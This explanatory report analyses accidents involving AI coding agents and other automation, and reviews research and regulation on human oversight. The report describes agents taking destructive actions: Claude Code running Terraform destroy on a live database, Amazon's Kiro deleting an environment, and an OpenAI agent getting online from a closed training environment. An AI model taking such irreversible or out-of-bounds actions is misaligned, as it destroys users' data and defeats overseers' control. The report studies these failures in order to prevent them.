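The owner of DataTalks.Club saw the destructive command and allowed it. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) dates the accident to the night of 26 February, though many reports place it in March 2026, when the press covered it.

Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment according to a written description. Terraform keeps a "state file" listing the equipment it is responsible for. The accident developed in several steps:

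1. Grigorev added the new site to the setup that already ran his course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent had advised him to keep them separate.
2. He had left the state file on his old computer. Terraform therefore treated the existing equipment as missing and began to create it again. He noticed the long list and stopped it.
3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state file to the new computer.
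4. The agent unpacked that file into the working folder, so Terraform's list now included the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command because it would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one. He thought this made sense and let it run.

The command deleted the platform's servers and a database with two and a half years of students' work. One table in the database had more than 1.9 million rows. Amazon's cloud service deleted the automatic backups along with the database, but Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

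Grigorev does not blame the model. He had switched off the agent's permission checks, and he told Rootly that he saw the command and did not stop it. Fortune (2026) also traced the accident to a small mistake in setting up the laptop. But Grigorev said that, working by hand, he would not have unpacked the live state file into that folder and then run "destroy". The agent had made the change that turned a reasonable-looking command into a disastrous one, and human approval offered little protection because Grigorev did not know about it.

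He stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, turned on deletion protection and created backups outside Terraform. He also gave the new site its own Terraform project. He still keeps both projects in the same Amazon account because full separation seemed too much work for one person.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

In mid-December 2025, a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers their costs stopped working in one region for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026). Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes. Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Ordinary programmed automation caused the far larger outage of October 2025.

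Amazon employees blamed how the company used AI. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention" and that the result was "entirely foreseeable". Employees also said the agent had the same permissions as a human operator and nobody had required the usual approval from a second person.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was a misconfigured role, which gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. It said that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. It had already told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI was a coincidence.

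The company and its employees also appear to disagree about a second incident. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error, but later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are compatible if, as Amazon had told the newspaper, the second incident happened but did not disrupt a service for AWS customers.

Both sides agree that the permissions were too broad, and a narrower role would have prevented the interruption whatever Kiro did. As Amazon says, a person or a script with the same role could have deleted the environment. But Kiro chose that step itself, so its involvement was not a coincidence. A model that chose a less drastic repair would also have prevented the interruption.

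Whether to blame AI therefore depends partly on how often an engineer with the same permissions would have made this choice. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The employees were anonymous, and some doubted the value of the AI tools the company was pressing them to use.

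### Destructive actions in developers' tests

Developers publish some tests of how often their models take destructive or unauthorised actions. In April 2026 Anthropic published a safety report, called a system card, for Claude Mythos Preview that also covered the model used at PocketOS (Anthropic, 2026). For one test, Anthropic took sessions in which an agent had done something destructive, restarted them from a point before that action and let the models continue. A second model judged the results.

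Opus 4.6 took a destructive action in about 40 to 48 percent of these continuations, and Mythos Preview in about 15 to 25 percent, according to *Claude Code*, a set of notes on the report. These figures don't measure how often the models do this in ordinary work, because every session had already gone wrong once. They are relevant to Crane's argument that a better model was no answer. He described Opus 4.6 as the best on sale, although Chandler notes that it had stopped being Anthropic's flagship in mid-April, shortly before the accident. In the same situations, a stronger model took destructive actions perhaps half as often, which is an improvement but far from a guarantee of safety.

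Later models have not improved steadily. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the older Mythos Preview in the company's tests of behaviour. In mid-2026 OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though the rates were low. In September OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions, in realistic tests of browsing and professional computer work.

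None of these tests measures how likely an agent is to destroy something during a normal day's work. Even a very low rate would matter for a heavy user. If an agent took a destructive step once in 10,000 tasks, a company that gave its agents 500 tasks a day could expect one about every 20 days. The harm would depend on what the agents' credentials allowed them to do.

### What would have prevented the harm

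| Case | Correct output | Hard limit | A person | Programmed automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes | Yes, a key that could not delete data | Only by approving the request beforehand | Possible, but somebody would have had to write the deletion |
| Replit | Yes | Yes, separate databases | Only by approving the change beforehand | Possible, for the same reason |
| DataTalks.Club | Yes, if the agent had checked the new state file | Yes, protection against deletion | Yes, but the owner lacked a crucial fact | Yes, Terraform did the deleting |
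| Amazon's Kiro | Yes | Yes, a narrower role | Probably, a second engineer | Yes, with the same role |

In every case, either better output from the model or a hard limit on its access would have prevented the accident, but the limit would have taken less work and been easier to check. An engineer can test in minutes whether a key can delete a database, but no set of tests can establish that a model will never try to delete one. Users still needed better output, because a limit protects the database but doesn't complete the task.

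### Changes at Railway and Amazon

Railway has extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API and now also delays the deletion of backups. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, egartei5 reports that in August 2026 a customer who had accidentally deleted a database service found the volume intact and awaiting deletion. It is unclear from the thread whether the customer had used the website or the API, so the case shows only that the recovery period works.

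The delay does not protect against commands run inside a database. Another customer accidentally deleted data that way and asked Railway for the same help as PocketOS. Railway replied in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that the two situations were very different, because its safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume. An agent with a database password could still erase the data without deleting the volume.

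Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a newer Railway service that uses short-lived keys, gives access only to projects the customer selects, and offers a fixed set of tools. The service limits how far a mistake can spread, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he writes that it is impossible for an agent to "go rogue" with this setup.

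After the Kiro incident, Amazon's cloud business trained staff and made review by a colleague mandatory before anyone gets access to live systems. In March 2026, its retail business investigated a separate series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the contributing factors listed in an internal note included new uses of generative AI, for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". The Financial Times reported that Amazon called the review "part of normal business". Requiring a senior engineer's approval can stop a bad change before it takes effect, but only if the engineer still reads the changes carefully after approving hundreds of harmless ones.

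## Whether people supervising automation catch its errors

Senior engineers at Amazon who approve AI-assisted changes have to find rare mistakes in mostly good work. Safety drivers, Tesla owners and the remote staff who respond to queries from driverless taxis have a similar job. Accident records cannot show how often they succeed. In experiments, researchers decide when the automation fails, so they can count how many failures people notice.

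### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the best-known account of the difficulty, is mainly about industrial plants. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, but after a long period of only watching may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, which nobody can do in an emergency. People usually take over when something is wrong,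 so they need more skill than they would in normal operation.

Bainbridge cited studies of vigilance which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively watch a display on which very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

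Bainbridge argued that when a company uses a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, a person cannot check those decisions as they happen. This is less true of many machine-learned systems, which can fail in situations that people find easy. Uber's software did not predict that a woman pushing a bicycle would continue across the road. An attentive driver would have expected it, so a person could supervise the car, although the work was tedious.

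### Experiments on monitoring and taking over

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

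After about 20 minutes, the people whose automated routine performed at a constant level detected substantially fewer of its failures. The researchers called this complacency. High reliability cannot be the whole explanation, because the constant routine performed poorly for some participants. People apparently checked the routine less when its performance never changed.

When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So people could do the job but neglected it when they had other work. This supports removing distractions such as the tablet that Uber gave its drivers. But the sessions lasted only half an hour, so the result does not show that someone with no other task would stay alert for a whole shift.

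Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules, and then take over when it failed. People who had a poorer understanding of the current situation took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris attributed the poorer understanding mainly to people passively receiving results instead of working them out. How much understanding people lost depended on how much control they had kept. If this explanation is right, a better display will only partly solve the problem.

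Automation can also hide the faults that people are supposed to find. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilots did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft then fell thousands of feet, and the pilots regained control seconds before it would have hit the Pacific. Bainbridge had warned of this effect and recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

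### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for and weighing other information. It leads people to follow wrong recommendations or to overlook problems that the computer did not point out.

In an experiment reported in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), student volunteers carried out cockpit tasks with or without a computer's help. When the computer gave them a deliberately wrong instruction, they made an error about 65 percent of the time, even though the flight instruments contradicted it. The students were not trained pilots, but research summarised in Gan and Gan's *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) found that experts are also prone to automation bias and that neither training nor instructions have prevented it.

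People may not defer to advice from computers more than to advice from other people. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites a study in which physicians received advice while interpreting chest X-rays. They performed roughly 40 percent worse when the advice was inaccurate than when it was accurate, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a human colleague.

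Omissions are especially hard to catch because there is no wrong answer on the screen for a supervisor to question. Shin wrote 64 radiology cases that each contained a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. Four language models reported the second finding almost every time when instructed to report everything significant, but in only 8 to 53 percent of cases when instructed to assess the nodule in detail.

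Radiologists make similar omissions. In an earlier experiment, 83 percent of those searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted. A model and a radiologist given the same narrow task may therefore miss the same thing. In a smaller test with 24 cases, Shin had a second model look for anything the first had left out, and it restored every missing finding. The cases were artificial and the models are no longer the newest, but adding a second model is cheap enough for a hospital to test on its own scans.

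### Whether more reliable automation makes supervision worse

As a system's errors become rarer, its supervisor gets less practice at finding them and has less reason to expect them. Kaber and Endsley write that complacency usually occurs with highly reliable automation. This does not mean that a company should prefer a less reliable system.

Suppose a program makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and its supervisor catches 80 percent of them, so 20 get through. A better program makes 10 errors in the same number of decisions, but its supervisor has grown inattentive and catches only 20 percent, so 8 get through. The second arrangement is safer, even with a much worse supervisor. It becomes dangerous if the company still assumes the supervisor catches 80 percent and gives the program more authority for that reason.

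Gan and Gan analyse a related problem with a mathematical model of an organisation that checks work using both people and an automatic checker. The better the checker, the less an extra unit of human skill reduces errors while the checker is working, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In their example, the share of errors detected varies with the quality of the checker:

| | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
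|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

These numbers come from assumptions, so they illustrate how the effect could arise but do not measure its size in any real organisation. In the model, skill is lost without anyone being complacent. Managers foresee the loss and accept it because maintaining the skill costs them more than it saves.

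Retraining people after the checker fails would be too late for the first errors. If training takes four months to take effect and people lose 10 percent of their skill each month, the organisation has to start with about 37 percent more skill than it needs. It could also accept more false alarms while the checker is failing. In the example, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent increases the detection rate from 21.5 to 50.6 percent.

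### Doctors' unaided performance after using AI

Colonoscopy provides some of the most direct evidence on whether experienced people lose skill after working with a machine-learned system. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

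The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction of AI with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

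Other changes over those months could still have contributed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and differences in the mix of patients. Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience also seem unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had become used to the software's marks. That would still harm patients but might be easier to reverse.

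*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

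| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on. Their apparent gain after it was removed almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination, so the study found no lasting gain or loss of skill.

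Both results could be correct. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall. If the Polish doctors mainly overlooked small growths, a similar decline might not have shown up in the Norwegian measure, which left out polyps under 5 millimetres. The Norwegian study was prospective and followed each doctor through all three phases, but some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. Together, the studies make it plausible that using AI worsens doctors' unaided performance, but they do not establish that medical AI generally has this effect. Neither study measured how often doctors notice that the software is wrong.

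### Approval requests from coding agents

A coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times in a session. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93 percent of these requests. After many harmless requests, a person clicks "yes" without reading the next one, a loss of attention that programmers call approval fatigue.

The approval rate alone does not prove that people have stopped reading the requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful user who refuses only that one will approve 99.9 percent. Measuring the quality of supervision would require knowing what share of the dangerous requests users refuse. Even careful reading might not be enough to catch errors, since the owner of DataTalks.Club read the command that deleted his database and thought it made sense.

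A company can reduce approval fatigue by letting an agent work freely on a copy of the system, where mistakes do little harm, and requiring approval only for actions that affect live data. The user then sees fewer requests, and a larger share of them deserve attention. This works only if the agent is prevented from acting outside the copy without approval.

### When supervision works

Supervisors need enough time to understand a problem and act. Bainbridge wrote that people may be able to shut a process down by hand if it can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A fault that develops within seconds requires a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. For software, requiring approval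 in advance can give a reviewer that time.

People supervising automation also need information that does not come from the system they are checking. The students in the cockpit experiment had such information and still followed the computer, so organisations may have to make people use it. For example, a doctor could record an opinion before seeing the AI's. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying "cognitive forcing" techniques, which are meant to make people think before they accept a recommendation. The Waymo agent who wrongly answered "No" about a school bus only had to reply to a question from the car, which is a poor way to encourage an independent look at the scene.

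Dividing the work differently can keep people involved. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students remove moving targets from a screen before they reached its centre, with ten divisions of labour between student and computer. The students removed the most targets when they decided what to do and the computer helped carry it out. They removed fewer when they worked entirely by hand or when the computer helped them choose a strategy. They also let the most targets reach the centre when working by hand, so some automation improved both measures. The task was a simple game, and the best division may be different in a hospital or a car.

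Regular practice helps preserve the skills needed to take over. In one study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent flying predicted how well a pilot flew a manual approach better than total experience did. Some American regulators require practice:

- An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.
- A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months, or else complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty.

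Such rules can miss the skill that matters, because a pilot may meet the first requirement while rarely flying by hand for long. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but government auditors found in 2016 that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so.

Alarms can help people notice rare events, but Bainbridge warned that too many flashing lights confuse operators. An alarm should also require the right response, which Tesla's early checks for a hand on the wheel did not.

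One person rarely has everything that supervision requires, so Gaube and colleagues propose several layers. A radiologist might correct the model's errors on individual scans while a developer monitors its results over weeks and a compliance officer checks whether the hospital meets its legal duties. The developer could notice a slow decline that would be hard to notice from one scan at a time. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a more demanding test than whether an organisation has appointed someone to do it.

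People and AI can do better together when these conditions hold. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI assistance raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. The doctor keeps searching and decides what to remove, while the software points out things the doctor might miss. Someone watching a car drive itself has a different job, so the trials do not show that a passive supervisor would do equally well.

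### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

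The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Much of Article 14 is consistent with the experiments. It makes the designer responsible for giving people the understanding they need and the power to intervene. The requirement to remain aware of automation bias is weaker, because telling people about the bias has not reliably prevented it. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

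In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and moving the blame to the person supervising it. Green would require a public agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and would have the public review both before the agency adopts the algorithm.

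Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can easily fail and may sometimes be impossible, but they regard it as one layer of protection, for risks that remain after technical safeguards. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and ensure accuracy, so a person is not supposed to make up for a bad model. This answers part of Green's criticism, but it does not help if a company relaxes the other safeguards because a person is watching, as Uber did when it switched off Volvo's automatic braking.

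The experiments support Green's demand for evidence more strongly than his general pessimism, since people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. Article 14 already uses the word "effectively", and regulators could ask companies to show that their oversight is effective. A hospital could insert known errors into the AI results that its radiologists review, without putting patients at risk, and count how many they catch. A radiologist who catches 90 percent of errors has only about a 4 percent chance of catching 30 in a row, so a perfect score on 30 would be good evidence of a rate above 90 percent. The hospital would have to hide the errors among ordinary cases, because people who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual.

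## What the model, the automation and the oversight each contributed

Supervisors catch only some of a system's errors, so the damage also depends on what else stands between an error and its effect. The four questions, asked of the main accidents, have these answers:

| Accident | Would a correct output have prevented it? | Would a hard limit? | Could a person? | Could programmed automation have done the same? |
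|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw landing, 1993 | Perhaps | No, an existing limit caused the delay | No | Yes, it did |
| Therac-25, the three explained overdoses | Yes | Yes, checks independent of the software | Not the operator | Yes, it did |
| Ionia robot line, 2015 | At that moment | Yes, a door that stops every zone involved | No, nobody was watching | Yes, it did |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Yes | Probably, a single activation | One crew of three managed it | Yes, it did |
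| Knight Capital, 2012 | Yes | Nearly all of the loss | Yes before trading, partly afterwards | Yes, it did |
| Amazon's cloud, October 2025 | Yes, that night | Probably | No | Yes, it did |
| Uber at Tempe, 2018 | Yes | Probably, Volvo's own braking | Yes | Yes, with a distracted driver |
| Avride, 2025 and 2026 | Yes | In some crashes | Unclear | Probably |
| Tesla's frontal collisions | In most | On unsuitable roads | In many | In many |
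| Cruise dragging, 2023 | Yes | Yes, staying put after the collision | Only someone in the car | Yes |
| Waymo and school buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | Yes, no driving while buses pick up children | Nobody was on board | Yes |
| Waymo in Austin, 12 January 2026 | The software was right | Probably, waiting for a second agent to agree | A person caused it | Yes |
| PocketOS and Replit | Yes | Yes, narrower access | Only by approving in advance | Possible, but less likely |
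| DataTalks.Club | Yes | Yes, protection against deletion | Yes, but the owner lacked a crucial fact | Yes |
| Amazon's Kiro | Yes | Yes, a narrower role | Probably | Yes, with the same role |

A correct output would have prevented nearly all of these accidents. This is less informative than it looks, because investigators study systems that did something wrong, and without the wrong action there would usually have been no accident. The correct output was also harder to achieve in some cases than in others. Knight needed to copy a program to one more server, while Uber needed software that could recognise a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night.

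It is more useful to divide the cases by whether a hard limit would have prevented the harm. In radiation treatment, trading and databases, a limit would have prevented all or nearly all of it. On the road the case for limits is weaker, seemingly because of what the limit has to recognise. A server can block every command to delete a database, regardless of why an agent sent it, and a trading system can add up orders and stop at a set total. But a limit cannot stop a car from hitting a pedestrian unless something recognises the pedestrian first, and engineers use machine learning for that task. Volvo's braking would probably have saved Elaine Herzberg, but it needed its own sensors and means of detecting her. Limits that need little or no recognition, such as a speed cap or a permitted area, cover only part of the danger.

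Most of these systems had some kind of supervisor, and the supervisors failed for different reasons. The Therac-25's operators had no time. The 737 MAX pilots and the owner of DataTalks.Club had time but lacked information. At Tempe and in many of the Tesla crashes, the driver had time and a clear view but was not looking. Only these inattentive drivers fit the everyday meaning of missing oversight, and Uber and Tesla had made their inattention more likely by how they divided the work between driver and automation.

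The harm in the coding-agent accidents would not have occurred without an error by a learned component. The same is probably true of the Tempe crash and most of Tesla's frontal collisions. Avride and Waymo have not disclosed whether the faulty parts of their software were learned, so outsiders cannot tell. In the Cruise accident, a learned prediction was correct, and the dragging resulted from a misjudged position and a wrong map. No accident resulted from a learned error alone; each also required something else, such as a key with too much access, a disabled brake or a driver looking elsewhere.

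The two 737 MAX crashes, which together killed more people than any other case in the table, were caused by programmed automation. Programmed automation could also have caused harm similar to that in every other row, so automation with too much authority is dangerous even without machine learning. Machine learning may still make such accidents more frequent, even where the last column is "yes". The cases are also not a representative sample, because investigators write long reports on disasters, while a limit that works usually leaves nothing to investigate. The Therac-20's blown fuses are a rare exception.

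### A formula for expected loss

Srivastava and Sah try to separate these contributions with a formula:

Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, for example by producing a wrong output. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A. E[S | H] is the average severity of harm when it occurs. Roughly, P(F) reflects the model, P(H | F, A) reflects the automation and the oversight together, and E[S | H] reflects the stakes.

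Srivastava and Sah score the level of automation from 0 to 1, using the highest of three grades: whether a person or the system decides, how hard it is for a person to override the system, and how slowly failures are discovered. They use the highest grade because a single gap may be enough to let a failure through.

In one example, a bank's program handles 1,000 loan applications a month and fails on 3 percent of them. Each failure that goes through costs the bank $50,000, so it loses $1,275,000 a month if 85 percent of the failures go through and $225,000 if human reviewers catch 85 percent. The reviewers cost $100,000 and reduce the bank's losses by $1,050,000.

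This result depends heavily on how many failures the reviewers catch. If they had become inattentive and caught only 20 percent, the bank would lose $1.2 million and the reviewers would save it $75,000, less than they cost. The formula is useful for this kind of check because an organisation has to state how well it thinks its supervisors perform in order to use it.

It is much less convincing when applied to Knight Capital. Srivastava and Sah start from the early estimate of the loss, $440 million. They set P(H | F, A) at 0.9 and the severity at $500 million, and solve for the probability of failure:

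P(F) = 440 ÷ (0.9 × 500) ≈ 0.98

They conclude that failure was almost certain each time Knight released software, but a single loss is not enough to estimate that probability, P(F). The expected loss per release is an average over all releases, including those where nothing went wrong. If only one release in 1,000 failed, the expected loss per release would be $450,000 on the same assumptions, even though the one bad release could still cost hundreds of millions. To estimate P(F), one would need to know how many releases Knight made and how many of them failed.

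The 0.9 has no better basis. It is the grade for Knight's automation, and the calculation uses it as if it were the probability of harm. The example later lowers the grade to 0.3 but sets the probability of harm at 0.15.

Srivastava and Sah then compare two ways in which Knight might have reduced the loss:

| Change | Probability of failure | Probability that a failure causes harm | Expected loss |
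|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.9 | $440 million |
| Better oversight | 0.98 | 0.15 | $74 million |
| Better testing | 0.1 | 0.9 | $45 million |

On these figures, better testing reduces the expected loss more than better oversight does, and doing both would reduce it to $7.5 million. Srivastava and Sah nevertheless conclude that Knight should have moved money from accuracy to controls on deployment. They reason that lowering the probability of harm from 1 to 0 would be worth $490 million (0.98 × $500 million). By the same reasoning, lowering the probability of failure from 1 to 0 would be worth nearly as much, $450 million. The better investment depends on how much each dollar lowers each probability, and the example includes no data on that.

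They generally advise spending more on controls when a large share of failures turn into harm. The formula alone implies the opposite, because preventing a failure is worth most when nearly every failure does harm. The advice holds only if neglected controls are cheap to improve. That was probably true at Knight, which had never connected its existing limit, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

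The better oversight in the example includes a switch that halts trading after five minutes. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so it would still have lost around $50 million. The switch would have reduced the severity of the harm but not its probability. In the calculation, however, better oversight lowers the probability and leaves the severity at $500 million. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that they don't know how severity varies with automation.

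The formula also excludes accidents in which nothing failed, because its derivation assumes that harm requires a failure. At Warsaw, for example, the software operated as designed. Calling every harmful output a failure would avoid this problem, but then testing a component against its specification would no longer measure P(F). The Waymo case in Austin does not fit the formula well either. The car's software correctly stopped for a school bus, and a person's answer set it moving again. In the formula, a correct output never leads to harm, so involving a person can only help.

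A company could estimate how much each factor contributed if it recorded the failures that somebody caught in time as well as those that did damage. Srivastava and Sah note that aviation has long collected such near misses through confidential reports, while the makers of medical AI have no equally standardised system.

### Time to harm and time to respond

Supervision can prevent harm only if a person has time to notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs.

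| Accident | Time until the harm | What happened to the response |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 at Tyler | Less than a second | The operator could not have noticed in time |
| Cruise dragging | A twentieth of a second between stopping and moving again | Remote staff took up to five seconds to connect |
| Uber at Tempe | 5.6 seconds after the sensors detected the victim | The driver was looking down |
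| PocketOS | Nine seconds | Nobody was watching, and no step required approval |
| Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 | Under four minutes after MCAS first activated | The crew cut the power within about 38 seconds but could not reverse the trim |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes, with losses throughout | Staff noticed at once but did not know what to stop |

The time available is a poor guide to whether a person can intervene successfully. An attentive driver at Tempe would probably have needed only a few seconds, while Knight's staff had 45 minutes and failed. This is mostly because a driver who sees someone in the road knows what to do, whereas Knight's engineers tried to diagnose the fault before stopping anything. A company can speed up the decision by settling in advance when staff should shut a system down without knowing the cause.

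OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central switch for models running on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that this switch halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the delay comes from computers briefly storing earlier permission checks, and that OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

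The 35 seconds the switch takes do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to stop the system. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a closed training environment sent questions to a chatbot on the internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If staff had decided to stop the run as soon as they acknowledged the alert, and had a working 35-second switch, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes instead of 2 hours and 42 minutes.

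Thirty-five seconds is almost four times as long as the PocketOS deletion took. A car travelling as fast as Uber's covers nearly 700 metres in that time. At Knight, however, a halt 35 seconds after the market opened would have kept the loss to about $6 million. OpenAI did not build its switch for cars or stockbrokers, but the comparison shows that such a switch can contain harm that builds up over minutes, though it acts too late to stop a single destructive command.

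### AI accidents as ordinary system accidents

Kroll and colleagues argue that the methods of safety engineering apply to AI just as they do to aircraft and power stations. They think organisations can reduce the risk of accidents but never eliminate it.

Their central argument is that people's bad decisions lead to accidents only when the structure of the system allows it. Engineers have always had to work with parts that fail and people who make mistakes. On this view, a wrong output from a learned component is another such failure, and the system around it should be built to limit the damage. More reliable components help, but components that all work correctly can still cause a disaster through the way they interact.

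Older systems also behaved unexpectedly. On one space shuttle mission, a crack in a circuit turned a diode into a capacitor, a different kind of electronic part, and the control modules then interpreted the same sensors differently. Kroll and colleagues take such surprises as a sign that people did not understand the system well enough, and they see no reason to treat surprises from AI as a separate category.

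Accidents with programmed and learned systems share several patterns: a change that makes an old function harmful, a backlog that grows faster than anyone can clear it, and early warnings that the company does not act on.

Software companies also run systems that are too complicated for anyone to understand completely. Kroll and colleagues point to site reliability engineering, which large internet companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree beforehand on an acceptable amount of downtime, called an error budget. If a service exceeds it, the engineers have grounds to delay new features. Managers can often overrule them, but the company deliberately makes this difficult and requires a review afterwards.

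An agreement like this might have settled the dispute in Austin, where the school district asked Waymo to stop driving at certain times and Waymo refused. Koopman asks what should make a company suspend its cars once there is proof that they are breaking traffic law. He also mentions milder measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep cars away from school buses. If Waymo had agreed in advance to act after a certain number of violations, the outcome would have depended less on its confidence in the latest update. However, error budgets suit downtime better than injuries, because reliability engineers accept some failure, while safety engineers aim to avoid certain losses altogether.

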